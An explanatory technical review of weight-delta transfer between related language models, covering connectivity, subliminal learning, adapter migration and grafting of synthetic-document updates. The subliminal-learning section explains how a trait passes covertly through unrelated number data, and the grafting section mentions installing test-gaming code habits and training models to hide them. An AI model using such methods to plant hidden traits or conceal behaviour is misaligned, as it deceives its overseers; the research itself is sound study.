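Enough separate training can break the connection between two related models altogether. In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) mixed the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models with those of their programming-focused descendants, Qwen2.5-Coder, which had about 5.5 trillion tokens of further pretraining. At the 7B size, the base model solved 63.4% of the problems in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and the Coder model solved 68.8%. A mixture 40% of the way from the base to the Coder model solved only 18.2%. Its average score on four tests of general knowledge and common sense was 43.8, compared with 68.8 for the base and 65.1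 for Coder. The pattern was the same at the two smaller sizes.

In the same study, supervised fine-tuning had no such effect. Baumann and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems for up to 20,000 steps and found no pronounced barrier between the starting model and any checkpoint they tested. Two models with a common ancestor can evidently be nearly interchangeable in weight space or as incompatible as unrelated models, depending on how much each has learned since.

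### The fourth corner

A post-training delta may not transfer between two models even if they are well connected, because adding it produces a model that a connectivity test doesn't evaluate. Let θ be the base model, C the change from continued pretraining, and Δ the post-training delta. The donor's post-trained model is θ + Δ and the recipient is θ + C, so adding the delta to the recipient gives θ + C + Δ. These four models are the corners of a parallelogram, and training has produced all of them except θ + C + Δ.

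An invented example shows what can go wrong. A model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is x²y². The base is at (0,0), the post-trained model at (1,0) and the recipient at (0,1), all with zero loss. The loss is also zero along the straight lines from the base to the other two models. The highest loss anywhere in the triangle formed by the three models is only 1/16, at (½, ½), midway between the post-trained model and the recipient. But adding the post-training change to the recipient gives (1,1), where the loss is 1.

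Interpolation would have looked safe here, because a mixture of the three known models always stays inside the triangle they form. Adding the delta at full strength is extrapolation, because it puts the transferred model outside that triangle. The transferred model and the base are on opposite sides of the midpoint between the post-trained model and the recipient, at equal distances from it. Adding the delta at half strength gives (½, 1), where the loss is ¼, which is one way to see why weaker deltas sometimes work better.

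Either change in this example is harmless alone, and the loss comes entirely from their interaction. It would be only 0.0001 at the fourth corner if both changes were a tenth as long, so a recipient that has drifted only a little may tolerate a delta that would ruin one that has drifted further. A connectivity test between the donor and the recipient can rule out pairs that won't work, but only testing the combined model shows whether a transfer has worked.

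### Subliminal learning

Experiments that don't involve adding weights also provide evidence that a shared base matters. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, generates data unrelated to the trait, and a "student" model trained on that data acquires the trait. The effect generally appeared only when the teacher and student started from the same model.

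*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for subliminal learning experiments. A teacher model receives a hidden instruction, such as one saying that it loves cats, and then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers. When they ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is, it names cats far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

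Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose that teacher and student both start at weights θ₀, and that the teacher's training moves it a short distance ε in a direction d. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes, measured at θ₀ on whatever inputs the student will see. In outline:

- The teacher's outputs on those inputs change by approximately εJd.
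- The student takes one gradient step, of size η, towards matching those outputs. For a squared-error loss, this moves its weights by ηεJᵀJd.
- The dot product of the student's movement with d is ηε‖Jd‖², which cannot be negative.

The student's first step therefore never goes against the teacher's, and it goes partly in the same direction whenever the teacher's change affects the outputs at all. This holds even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait, but both models must start at θ₀. A student that starts elsewhere has a different J, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides the teacher's training, so its step could point in any direction relative to d.

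The student can recover a blurred version of the teacher's weight delta from the teacher's outputs because the two models' weights share coordinates. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that this is guaranteed only for the first step and may not hold once the teacher has moved far from the starting point.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens after that first step, using a small handwritten-digit classifier with ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. They trained a teacher to classify digits with the ten outputs. They then trained a student, starting from the same random weights, only to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student never saw a digit in training, yet it classified 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

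At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that would improve digit classification with the direction that training actually took. The two agreed on 78% of steps, but only weakly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When they removed the shared component, digit accuracy fell to 10%, while the student copied the spare outputs as well as before. The student had therefore learned to read digits through many small steps in a helpful direction.

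*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect in language models to a single direction in the model's internal activations. Pushing the activations along this direction makes the model favour cats and slightly changes which numbers it picks. The student learns the direction from the numbers and acquires the preference with it. Other models represent cats by a different direction, so the same numbers don't give them the preference. In one test, a direction taken from Olmo 3 7B made that model worse at predicting the numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait. For Instruct and Think, two post-trained versions of Olmo 3 7B, each model's direction did help it predict the other's numbers.

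The effect is fragile even between copies of one model. Nief and colleagues found that its strength depends on the rank of the LoRA update, that it disappears with full fine-tuning, and that it weakens or vanishes if the student's system prompt changes between training and testing. They found no effect in Llama 3.1. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the effect but reports none in Ministral, one of the models tested. Because some models fail to pass a trait even to their own copies, a failed transfer between two different models is by itself weak evidence that transfer requires a shared pretraining history.

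Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the most careful test of the role of shared history, described in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small base models that differ in controlled ways, and gave teachers a preference for some animal. The table shows how many students, after training on a teacher's numbers, favoured the animal more strongly than every student in a control group did. The gain is the median rise in the animal's probability among those students, in percentage points.

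| What teacher and student share | Pythia-160M: share of students | Pythia-160M: gain | OLMo-1B: share of students | OLMo-1B: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same finished base model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initial random weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

"Pretraining data" here means the same texts in the same order for Pythia, and the same collection of texts for OLMo. Some transfer survived every change, including changes of size and architecture, so a shared base is not necessary. But sharing one made the effect many times stronger in Pythia and about three to five times stronger in OLMo. Sharing only the random initial weights helped somewhat in Pythia and not at all in OLMo. The advantage seems to come from sharing the fully pretrained base model, not its initial weights.

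Even here, it was hard to establish which models shared a starting point. Tang and colleagues had to pretrain two replacements after discovering that some published Pythia variants, supposedly pretrained from different random weights, had started from the same ones.

A shared base isn't sufficient for transfer. When teacher and student both came from the same early checkpoint of a Pythia-160M model, the teacher's numbers transferred little of its preference, although the teacher had learned that preference almost perfectly. Transfer rose sharply only at checkpoints from later in pretraining. Some checkpoints also worked better as teachers, and others as students.

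In a second set of experiments, Tang and colleagues had the student write ordinary text and learn from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token. Preferences then moved between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and students from the teacher's own base no longer had a consistent advantage. Unlike a weight, which has a meaning only inside its own network, a token means the same thing to any two models with the same vocabulary. The probabilities also included the teacher's scores for animal names, so the student received fairly direct information about the trait. Removing 43 animal-name tokens from the training signal sharply reduced the transfer, and almost eliminated it from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

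## How transfer decays as the base model keeps training

As a recipient model keeps training, its weights move away from those where the donor's post-training began. The post-training delta stays the same, but the network it is added to changes. A short calculation shows how this weakens the transfer, and why the amount of extra training poorly predicts how much.

### The interaction term

Let S(θ) be any smooth score of a model's behaviour, such as the average log-probability it gives to the right answers on a test. The donor's base has weights θ, and post-training changed them by Δ. The recipient has drifted from the same base by δ (the change called C in the fourth-corner example), so its weights are θ + δ. For a small change v in the weights,

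S(θ + v) ≈ S(θ) + gᵀv + ½vᵀHv

The gradient g lists how fast the score rises as each weight increases. The product gᵀv is found by multiplying g and v position by position and adding the results. The Hessian H is a square table with a row and a column for every weight. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of g changes as weight j increases.

On its own base, the delta changes the score by gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ. To get its effect on the recipient, set v to δ + Δ, then to δ, and subtract the second result from the first:

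S(θ + δ + Δ) − S(θ + δ) ≈ gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ + δᵀHΔ

The original effect remains, and the drift adds an interaction term, δᵀHΔ, which is the sum of δᵢHᵢⱼΔⱼ over every pair of weights. A pair contributes only if further training moved weight i, post-training moved weight j, and moving one weight changes the effect of moving the other.

Suppose a hidden unit outputs a × b, with a = 1 and b = 2, and the score is that output. Post-training adds a delta of 1 to b, which raises the output by 1. If continued pretraining has lowered a to 0.5, the same delta raises the output by only 0.5. The drift in a is −0.5 and the Hessian entry for a and b is 1, so the interaction is −0.5 × 1 × 1 = −0.5, which equals the change in the delta's effect.

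Doubling the drift in the same direction doubles the interaction but leaves the original effect unchanged, so enough drift can cancel or reverse the benefit when the interaction is negative. The interaction can also be positive, which makes the delta work better on the recipient than on its own base. Even after a long drift, it can be close to zero if the weights that moved have little influence on the effect of the delta's changes.

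The approximation holds only for small changes. In the earlier example with the loss x²y², every entry of H is zero at the base, so the formula gives no interaction, yet the loss at the fourth corner is 1. The exact interaction is the average of δᵀHΔ over the whole parallelogram spanned by δ and Δ. In that example, the entry linking x and y is 4xy, which averages 1 over the unit square. If the curvature increases as the base model drifts, transfer can decay more than proportionally to the drift.

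### Five checkpoints of one model

Lin and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2 7B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints. Checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 come from ordinary pretraining, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps, and checkpoint 3 marks its end. Checkpoints 4 and 5 come from mid-training, after 6,000 and 12,000 further steps, and checkpoint 5 is the finished base model.

They fine-tuned each of five checkpoints on the same 220,000 mathematics examples from the Tülu 3 data, subtracted the starting weights to get its delta, and added each delta to the other four checkpoints. These deltas come from SFT on one subject, so they are much narrower than a full post-training delta. But every recipient has a reference model trained with exactly the donor's recipe, which the Llama transfers lacked. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, with the share of the gap closed in brackets.

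| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delta | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| With delta from 1 | – | 26.6 (23%) | 32.0 (21%) | 27.5 (−330%) | 19.6 (−459%) |
| With delta from 2 | 19.0 (18%) | – | 39.8 (43%) | 25.9 (−345%) | 17.3 (−482%) |
| With delta from 3 | 14.3 (3%) | 25.0 (18%) | – | 68.6 (37%) | 70.3 (48%) |
| With delta from 4 | 11.8 (−4%) | 18.0 (−4%) | 22.6 (−5%) | – | 77.1 (116%) |
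| With delta from 5 | 11.9 (−4%) | 16.0 (−11%) | 24.0 (−1%) | 72.9 (75%) | – |
| Fine-tuned directly | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

The best transfer is between the two mid-training checkpoints. With the delta from checkpoint 4, checkpoint 5 scores 77.1, against 75.5 after its own fine-tuning. The margin is about 21 of the test's 1,319 questions, so it is safer to call this a tie. The delta from checkpoint 3 closes about half the gap between checkpoint 5's scores before and after fine-tuning. The delta from checkpoint 1 cuts checkpoint 5's accuracy from 65.5 to 19.6. (One sentence of the paper gives 10.6, but the result tables give 19.6.) The huge negative percentages for the gap closed exaggerate the damage because checkpoint 5 had only 10 points to gain, but a loss of 46 points is still severe.

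Transferring a delta does damage mostly when it moves from an earlier checkpoint to a later one. Deltas from checkpoints 1 and 2 lower the later models' scores by between 37 and 48 points, while deltas from checkpoints 4 and 5 lower the three earlier models' scores by at most 3.4 points. Part of the reason is that a model scoring 13 or 24 has few points to lose. The deltas also differ because fine-tuning checkpoint 1 had to teach a weak model to solve word problems, whereas fine-tuning checkpoint 4 only had to improve a skill the model had already gained in mid-training. A model without that skill would gain little from the improvements.

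The collapse does not appear on MATH500, a sample of 500 competition problems. The delta from checkpoint 1 raises checkpoint 4 from 11.6 to 19.2 and lowers checkpoint 5 only from 16.6 to 15.6. All five base models score below 17 on this test, so again the scores had little room to fall. Transfers that work well on the other test also work well here. The delta from checkpoint 4 raises checkpoint 5 to 34.2, compared with 33.0 for direct fine-tuning.

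### What changed at mid-training

Lin and colleagues conclude that stronger models make better use of a transferred delta, and they suggest that this is an emergent ability. They also conclude that transfer works best between models that are close together in a linearly connected region of weight space.

The table doesn't support the first conclusion as it stands. Checkpoints 4 and 5 are the strongest recipients, but they also have by far the worst failures. They do well with each other's deltas, but they are only 6,000 steps apart, while the three weaker checkpoints are at least 300,000 steps from one another. Checkpoint 3 was the only weak recipient with a donor that close, and the delta from checkpoint 4 lowered its score from 24.4 to 22.6. But mid-training began between those two checkpoints, so the change in training data, rather than checkpoint 3's weakness, may have caused the failure.

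As for the second conclusion, the paper gives no measurements of loss barriers or distances between weights for any pair, even in the appendices. It infers connectivity from the order of the checkpoints and from the same transfer results that connectivity was meant to explain.

Training steps are not the right measure of closeness. Checkpoint 3 had trained for 329,000 steps since checkpoint 2, and the delta from checkpoint 2 still closed 43% of checkpoint 3's gap. After 6,000 more steps, at checkpoint 4, the same delta ruined performance. Those 6,000 steps were mid-training, which, unlike the earlier training, used high-quality web text and specialised material meant to strengthen science and mathematics. Mid-training raised GSM8K accuracy from 24.4 to 64.5, and it may also have moved the weights a long way. Data, ability and possibly distance all changed at once, and the experiment has no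 control that changes just one of them, such as 6,000 extra steps on ordinary web text.

A second experiment in the same paper suggests that transfer depends on the subject. Lin and colleagues took the real post-training deltas of OLMo 2 7B, which include SFT, DPO and RLVR, and added them to earlier checkpoints. The table shows results for the full delta. The post-trained OLMo 2 7B, built on checkpoint 5, scores 85.3 on GSM8K and 75.6 on IFEval.

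| Recipient | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | IFEval before | IFEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 3 | 24.4 | 40.2 | 15.7 | 68.3 |
| Mid-training, 7,000 steps | 63.7 | 82.8 | 16.1 | 72.1 |

Nobody has post-trained checkpoint 3 directly, so the finished model serves as the reference, though it is a demanding one. Applied to checkpoint 3, which predates mid-training, the delta closed 88% of the gap to the finished model on instruction following but only 26% on mathematics. Evidently the delta contains a way of responding that transfers to an earlier base, while its mathematical gains depend on what the base learned in mid-training.

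Transfer fails when the recipient is too early in training. One checkpoint, labelled as earlier than all five, scored 25.0 on MMLU before the delta was added, the score expected from guessing among four options. Adding the full delta raised its IFEval score only from 12.2 to 13.3 and lowered its MMLU score to 1.4, so it could no longer even guess in the expected form.

### Direct measurements of drift

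Qin, Qian and colleagues (2023) had already plotted connectivity and decay on the same graph in *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training*, using RoBERTa, a small model from 2019 that fills in missing words. They continued its pretraining on biomedical papers, then on Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news, for 12,500 steps each. Throughout, they repeatedly applied task-specific weights learned on the original model.

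Accuracy with the old weights fell quickly at the start of the biomedical training, then levelled off far above that of the same model with no task training. The interaction term alone would suggest a steady decline, so the plateau means that later drift either slowed or went in directions that barely affected what the old weights had changed.

Qin and colleagues also measured connectivity. They fine-tuned the original and updated models on one biomedical task, then tested 25 mixtures along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The mixtures did about as well as the two fine-tuned models, with a small dip in the middle that hardly changed between 2,500 and 12,500 steps of further pretraining. For a RoBERTa pretrained separately from scratch, the dip was large. So the updated models stayed connected to the original even after the old weights had become much less effective on them.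 This is the fourth-corner problem in a real network. Lin and colleagues' connected region may be necessary for transfer, but it can't be the whole explanation.

The kind of text mattered more than the amount. The old weights worked best on the final model, which had trained longest and finished on news. That model also had better connectivity with the original than the one that stopped after the Amazon reviews. Qin and colleagues suggest that news resembles RoBERTa's original training data. In a similar experiment in *ReLoRA*, with Llama 3.1 8B and the same four kinds of text, transfer was also best after the last stage, news.

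Another possible cause of decay is that models grow more fragile as they train. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to longer-trained models. Random noise is as likely to point uphill as downhill, so its first-order effect averages out and the rise in perplexity comes from curvature. A larger H would also make the interaction term larger. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) describes a related instability in OLMo checkpoints, where longer pretraining can make the outcome of fine-tuning on GSM8K more sensitive to small disturbances.

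This might help explain why early deltas damage late checkpoints, but it can't explain the break at mid-training, because early deltas improved checkpoint 3, which had trained almost as long as checkpoint 4. Springer and colleagues also found that longer pretraining eventually hurt fine-tuned OLMo-1B models, starting at about 2.5 trillion tokens, but they saw no such effect in 7B models trained on up to 3 trillion.

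### Old adapters on updated models

Companies that maintain many LoRA updates (often called adapters) need a way to carry them over every time the base model changes. In *PORTLLM*, Khan, Li and colleagues (2024) propose adding the old update, unchanged, to the new base. They trained rank-8 LoRA updates for seven tasks on Mistral 7B, updated the original model on OpenOrca, a large set of instructions with answers, and then added the old updates to the result.

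| Task | Updated model | With old LoRA update | With new LoRA update | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 87.5 | 90.2 | 90.7 | 87% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 82.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 99% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 74.8 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 97% |
| RTE (inference) | 75.1 | 89.2 | 89.9 | 95% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 75.1 | 85.0 | 86.1 | 91% |
| WNLI (pronouns) | 57.7 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 104% |
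| GSM8K | 15.2 | 41.3 | 35.0 | 132% |

These results are excellent, but the base model probably drifted only mildly. The update used instruction data, although the paper calls it continued pretraining, and in most experiments it was itself a rank-64 LoRA update. Updating all the weights on OpenOrca gave similar scores, so the low rank was not essential, but that run used the same instruction data.

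Khan and colleagues also updated the base model four times in a row on different instruction datasets. Accuracy with the old LoRA update held up through the third round on most tasks, then fell. Over the four rounds, it was 41.3, 42.2, 38.2 and 31.8 on GSM8K, and 85.0, 84.4, 85.1 and 80.2 on WinoGrande. The base model without any LoRA update also got worse on several tasks in the fourth round, so part of the decline comes from the base model itself.

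Their theoretical argument is weaker than their results. They show that the difference between the old LoRA update and a freshly trained one is tiny compared with the model's full weights, about 1/79 of their size on BoolQ, and conclude that it is negligible. But a LoRA update is also tiny compared with the full weights, and leaving it out lowers the WNLI score by 25 points. It is more useful to compare the difference with the size of the update, though even that comparison doesn't account for the curvature of the loss.

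Transfer is harder between real model releases. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, moved LoRA updates from Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, treating the newer model as a continuation of the older one. They used separate updates for mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP).

| Test | Old update on Qwen2 | Old update on Qwen2.5 | New update on Qwen2.5 | Old update, trained to transfer |
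|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 40.0 | 84.9 | 84.6 |
| MATH | 44.1 | 32.1 | 49.3 | 47.7 |
| HumanEval | 62.8 | 75.6 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| MBPP | 68.5 | 69.8 | 72.0 | 74.1 |

Between the same two base models, the programming update lost nothing when transferred, while the mathematics update lost half its GSM8K accuracy. The drift δ was identical in both cases, so no measure of distance between the bases could have predicted the difference, and the interaction between drift and update must also depend on the delta. The same division appeared between InternLM2 and InternLM2.5, two versions of another Chinese model. On common-sense tests, the transferred Qwen update scored 83.8 on ARC Challenge, slightly above a newly trained one, but only 18.1 on BoolQ, far below what guessing yes or no would give. A score that low suggests answers in the wrong form, or systematically reversed, more than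 lost knowledge.

The last column of the table shows results from a modified version of the original fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues compared the internal activity of the fine-tuned Qwen and InternLM versions and found that attention looked similar across releases, while the feed-forward layers, which store much of a model's factual knowledge, looked different. They therefore fine-tuned the old model while randomly switching off feed-forward layers and some of the units inside them, so that the update couldn't depend on any one of them. The resulting updates transferred to the new release with almost no loss. This shows that decay depends partly on how the donor learned the delta, and not only on what happened to the recipient afterwards. It doesn't prove that the feed-forward layers cause the decay, because randomly switching off parts of a model makes many kinds of training more robust,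 and Gu and colleagues compared the activity by eye.

Average scores can hide how much a model's answers change. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained personal LoRA updates for 19 users, who each tagged films in their own way, and copied the updates from Qwen3-4B to a refreshed version with the same architecture. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average, but the refreshed model got wrong 23% of the films that the old one had tagged correctly, and it did worse for 18 of the 19 users.

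### Training again after the transfer

Where some training is affordable, a bad transfer turns out to matter much less. Lin and colleagues took all the models they had made by adding deltas and fine-tuned each again on the same mathematics data. For checkpoint 5, the GSM8K scores were:

| Starting point | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No delta | 65.5 | 75.5 |
| Delta from checkpoint 1 | 19.6 | 78.6 |
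| Delta from checkpoint 2 | 17.3 | 78.7 |
| Delta from checkpoint 3 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Delta from checkpoint 4 | 77.1 | 77.2 |

The two checkpoint 5 models damaged by early deltas scored as well as the best models after 30,000 steps of fine-tuning, so a 46-point drop on a test was a poor sign of how much mathematical ability they had lost. Across all five checkpoints, all 20 combinations beat direct fine-tuning on GSM8K, by 0.5 to 6.9 points, and 17 of the 20 beat it on MATH500.

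The comparison favours transfer somewhat, since a model with a delta has in effect trained on the examples twice, once through the donor and once itself. A fair comparison would use a model fine-tuned directly for twice as long, but the experiment doesn't include one. Lin and colleagues do report that models starting from a transferred delta improved faster during training and reached a higher peak. On three tests outside the training data, checkpoint 5 with the delta from checkpoint 4 scored two points higher than with direct fine-tuning on hard science questions, two points lower on word problems with tables, and the same on simple arithmetic problems.

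They also tried fine-tuning at each checkpoint and carrying the enlarged delta to the next. At checkpoint 3 this scored 67.0, compared with 62.7 for transferring only the delta from checkpoint 2 and 60.4 for direct fine-tuning. By checkpoint 5 the advantage over a single transfer had shrunk to 0.3 points.

*ReLoRA* turns this into a maintenance procedure for LoRA updates. Instead of adding the old update at full strength, it starts from a weighted mixture,

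starting update = α × (change in the base model) + β × (old LoRA update)

after compressing the base model's change to the same low rank. A search over 20 trial settings picks α and β using 512 held-out examples. Fine-tuning then begins with a penalty for straying from the starting point and later relaxes it. The chosen β was between 1.4 and 1.9 in every case, which suggests that drift had weakened the old update more than it had misdirected it.

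The paper's evidence against plain addition is hard to interpret. With both coefficients set to 1, accuracy was 35.6% on 20News, a test of sorting messages by topic, and 52.4% on MMLU, compared with 77.2% and 73.4% with tuned values. But the formula adds the mixture to the updated model, which already contains the change in the base, so α = 1 appears to count that change twice. If so, plain addition would be α = 0 and β = 1.

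For Llama 3.1 8B updated on OpenOrca, LoRA updates trained from scratch averaged 88.8% accuracy over six tasks, compared with 89.2% for those trained starting from the old updates and 89.9% for *ReLoRA*. Training from scratch took 12,628 minutes in total, starting from the old updates took 6,671, and *ReLoRA* took 5,437, so most of the time saved came from reusing the old updates.

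## Whether updates learned before post-training can be added after it

The experiments with drifting base models add a fixed post-training delta Δ to a changed base and test how well its effects persist. They can also be read as tests of adding a base-model update to a finished assistant. If U is the change that extra training makes to the base, adding Δ to the changed base gives θ_base + U + Δ, and adding U to the finished assistant gives exactly the same weights. Huang and colleagues' Traditional Chinese model is therefore also Llama 2 Chat plus a Chinese update.

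The harder question is whether this sum resembles the model developers would get by running post-training again on the changed base. If post-training made the same changes regardless of what the base had learned, the two models would match, and developers could add new pretraining material to a finished assistant.

### Grafting synthetic documents

Safety researchers often want to give a model a particular belief or habit, either to improve the model or to build a test subject with a known flaw. In synthetic document fine-tuning, another model generates thousands of articles, reports and messages written as if the belief were true, and the target model trains on them by ordinary next-token prediction. Training on the documents before post-training is the most realistic approach, but every change to them then requires another full round of post-training, so researchers usually train the finished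 assistant on them instead.

Nutter and colleagues propose grafting as a better shortcut. They train the base model on the documents, usually with LoRA, and add the resulting update U to the post-trained model:

θ_graft = θ_post + αU

The strength α is normally 1. They compare the graft with three other models:

- the unmodified post-trained model
- a directly trained model, made by training the post-trained model on the same documents
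- a mid-trained model, made by training the base model on the documents and then running post-training on the result

A graft should install the intended belief without disturbing others. To measure belief, the researchers ask the model whether something is real or fictional and record the probability it gives to "real". They compare real things such as penicillin with well-known fictions and with names they invented. They call it reality drift when a model starts to treat the invented names as real. They also ask the model to choose between pairs of items and fit a probability p that it prefers one to the other. Their measure of decisiveness is the average of |2p − 1| as a percentage, which is 0 for a model that chooses at random and 100 for one with firm preferences.

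### When the order of training matters

Let P(θ) be the change that post-training makes to a model with starting weights θ, and let U be the mid-training update. After post-training, the mid-trained model is θ_base + U + P(θ_base + U), while the graft is θ_base + U + P(θ_base). They are identical only if post-training makes the same change to both starting models.

A single step of gradient descent shows why it generally won't. Let g_A and H_A be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on the documents, g_B and H_B those of the post-training loss, and η the step size. A step on the documents moves the weights by −ηg_A, and this changes the post-training gradient from g_B to about g_B − ηH_B g_A. Training in the two orders therefore gives

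- documents first: θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A
- post-training first: θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B

The graft is the sum of two steps, both computed at the original weights, so it has neither η² term. The discrepancy comes from curvature that links the two changes, as does the interaction term for transferred deltas.

The difference between the two orders is η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), which *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) uses to predict which order gives the lower loss on a target task. In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney (2026) trained four language models on pairs of data sources in both orders. After one step on each source, the predicted difference identified which model came from which order in 92% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. This trace faded with further training. Real post-training takes many steps and usually uses optimizers such as AdamW, which carry running averages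 from step to step. Sweeney notes that these optimizers make the effect of reordering proportional to η instead of η², which is a larger effect when steps are small.

Order can matter even more when a model learns from its own answers, because changing the model also changes the training data. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, trained the 4B base version of Qwen3 to match a 14B teacher's judgements of answers the smaller model wrote. A brief round of SFT beforehand raised the smaller model's accuracy on mathematics and science problems from 33.6% to 35.4% and prevented a later decline. RLVR beforehand brought the model to 38.5%, but training with the same teacher then lowered its accuracy to 28.4%.

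### Beliefs installed with less damage

The main grafting experiments used four behaviours, such as promoting animal welfare and writing code that passes only the given tests. The table shows average scores after training on the documents. "Target belief" is the probability the model assigns to the invented companies, people and models in the documents being real. Another model scored how strongly each model showed the intended behaviour.

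| Measure | Qwen3-14B: unmodified | Trained directly | Graft | Llama 3.3 70B: unmodified | Trained directly | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target belief | 25.1 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 38.5 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| Intended behaviour | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 | 27.2 | 74.6 | 42.5 |
| Belief in real minus invented things | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
| Decisiveness | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
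| Capability and tool use | 80.7 | 75.1 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

Direct training and grafting both installed the target belief almost completely, but direct training distorted other beliefs much more. The directly trained Qwen models assigned a 55% probability to Harry Potter being real, compared with 25% for the grafted models and 1% for the unmodified model.

The Llama results are harder to interpret because direct training raised the intended behaviour by 47 points, while the graft raised it by only 15. Some of the graft's advantage could come from changing the model less. A further stage of training, intended to teach the models to hide the behaviour, reduced the graft's average deficit on Llama from 32 points to 2.

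Nutter and colleagues tested the objection more directly in a separate experiment. They taught Qwen3-14B five false facts, including that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and stopped direct training early, when belief had reached about the same level as in the grafted models. The directly trained models scored 84.2 for belief and the grafted models 81.8. Decisiveness was 33.1 after direct training and 60.1 after grafting, which is close to the unmodified model's 65.3. Average capability was 66.3 after direct training and 78.1 after grafting, compared with 78.9 for the unmodified model. At similar levels of belief, then, an update learned on the base model disturbs the effects of post-training much less than direct training does.

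The graft's advantage was smaller on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. Decisiveness fell from 67.7 to 63.4 with the graft and to 56.8 with direct training. The difference between belief in real and invented things was nearly the same for both methods, at 79.5 with the graft and 77.0 with direct training. This test covered one behaviour and one training run.

### Comparison with a mid-trained model

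A graft can do less damage than direct training without being equivalent to mid-training. To compare grafting with mid-training, Nutter and colleagues mid-trained Qwen3-14B's base on animal-welfare documents mixed with ordinary web text, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. They also mid-trained a control model on ordinary text alone and gave it the same post-training. To make the graft, they subtracted the control model from the animal-welfare model, both taken before post-training, and added the difference to the post-trained control model. The subtraction removes the effect of the ordinary text.

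| Measure | Control | Mid-trained | Trained directly | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | 28.6 | 45.9 | 65.8 | 72.4 |
| GSM8K | 81.8 | 91.8 | 2.5 | 64.5 |
| MMLU | 74.9 | 73.7 | 54.3 | 63.7 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 5.0 | 7.4 | 47.0 | 31.8 |
| Decisiveness | 17.6 | 16.3 | 10.8 | 14.3 |

The graft is closer to the mid-trained model than direct training is on every row except the first, but it is a rough approximation. It raised the intended behaviour by 44 points over the control, compared with 17 for mid-training. It lost 17 points on GSM8K, while the mid-trained model gained 10.

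The comparison also depends on the learning rate used for direct training. In one run with a rate five times lower, the directly trained model scored 56.7 for the intended behaviour and 87 on GSM8K, and on those two measures it resembled the mid-trained model more than the graft did. Nutter and colleagues acknowledge that 200,000 examples are only a fraction of commercial post-training. The control's decisiveness score of 17.6, against 65.3 for Alibaba's post-trained Qwen3-14B, shows how much lighter their post-training was.

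### One graft across the stages of Olmo 3

If post-training doesn't change an update's effect, one update should work at every later stage. Nutter and colleagues tested this on the published checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B. They trained one animal-welfare update on the base model, which in Olmo's case comes after mid-training, and added it to checkpoints taken after SFT, DPO and RL. They did this for both the ordinary Instruct model and the reasoning model, Think, which come from separate branches of post-training. For comparison, they trained other updates at the later checkpoints.

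The base update preserved the models' preferences at every stage. The final Instruct model's decisiveness was 61.3 without an update and 63.4 with the base update, but between 31.9 and 44.2 with updates learned after post-training had begun. Even an update learned just after SFT caused this drop, so the base update preserved preferences because it was learned before any post-training.

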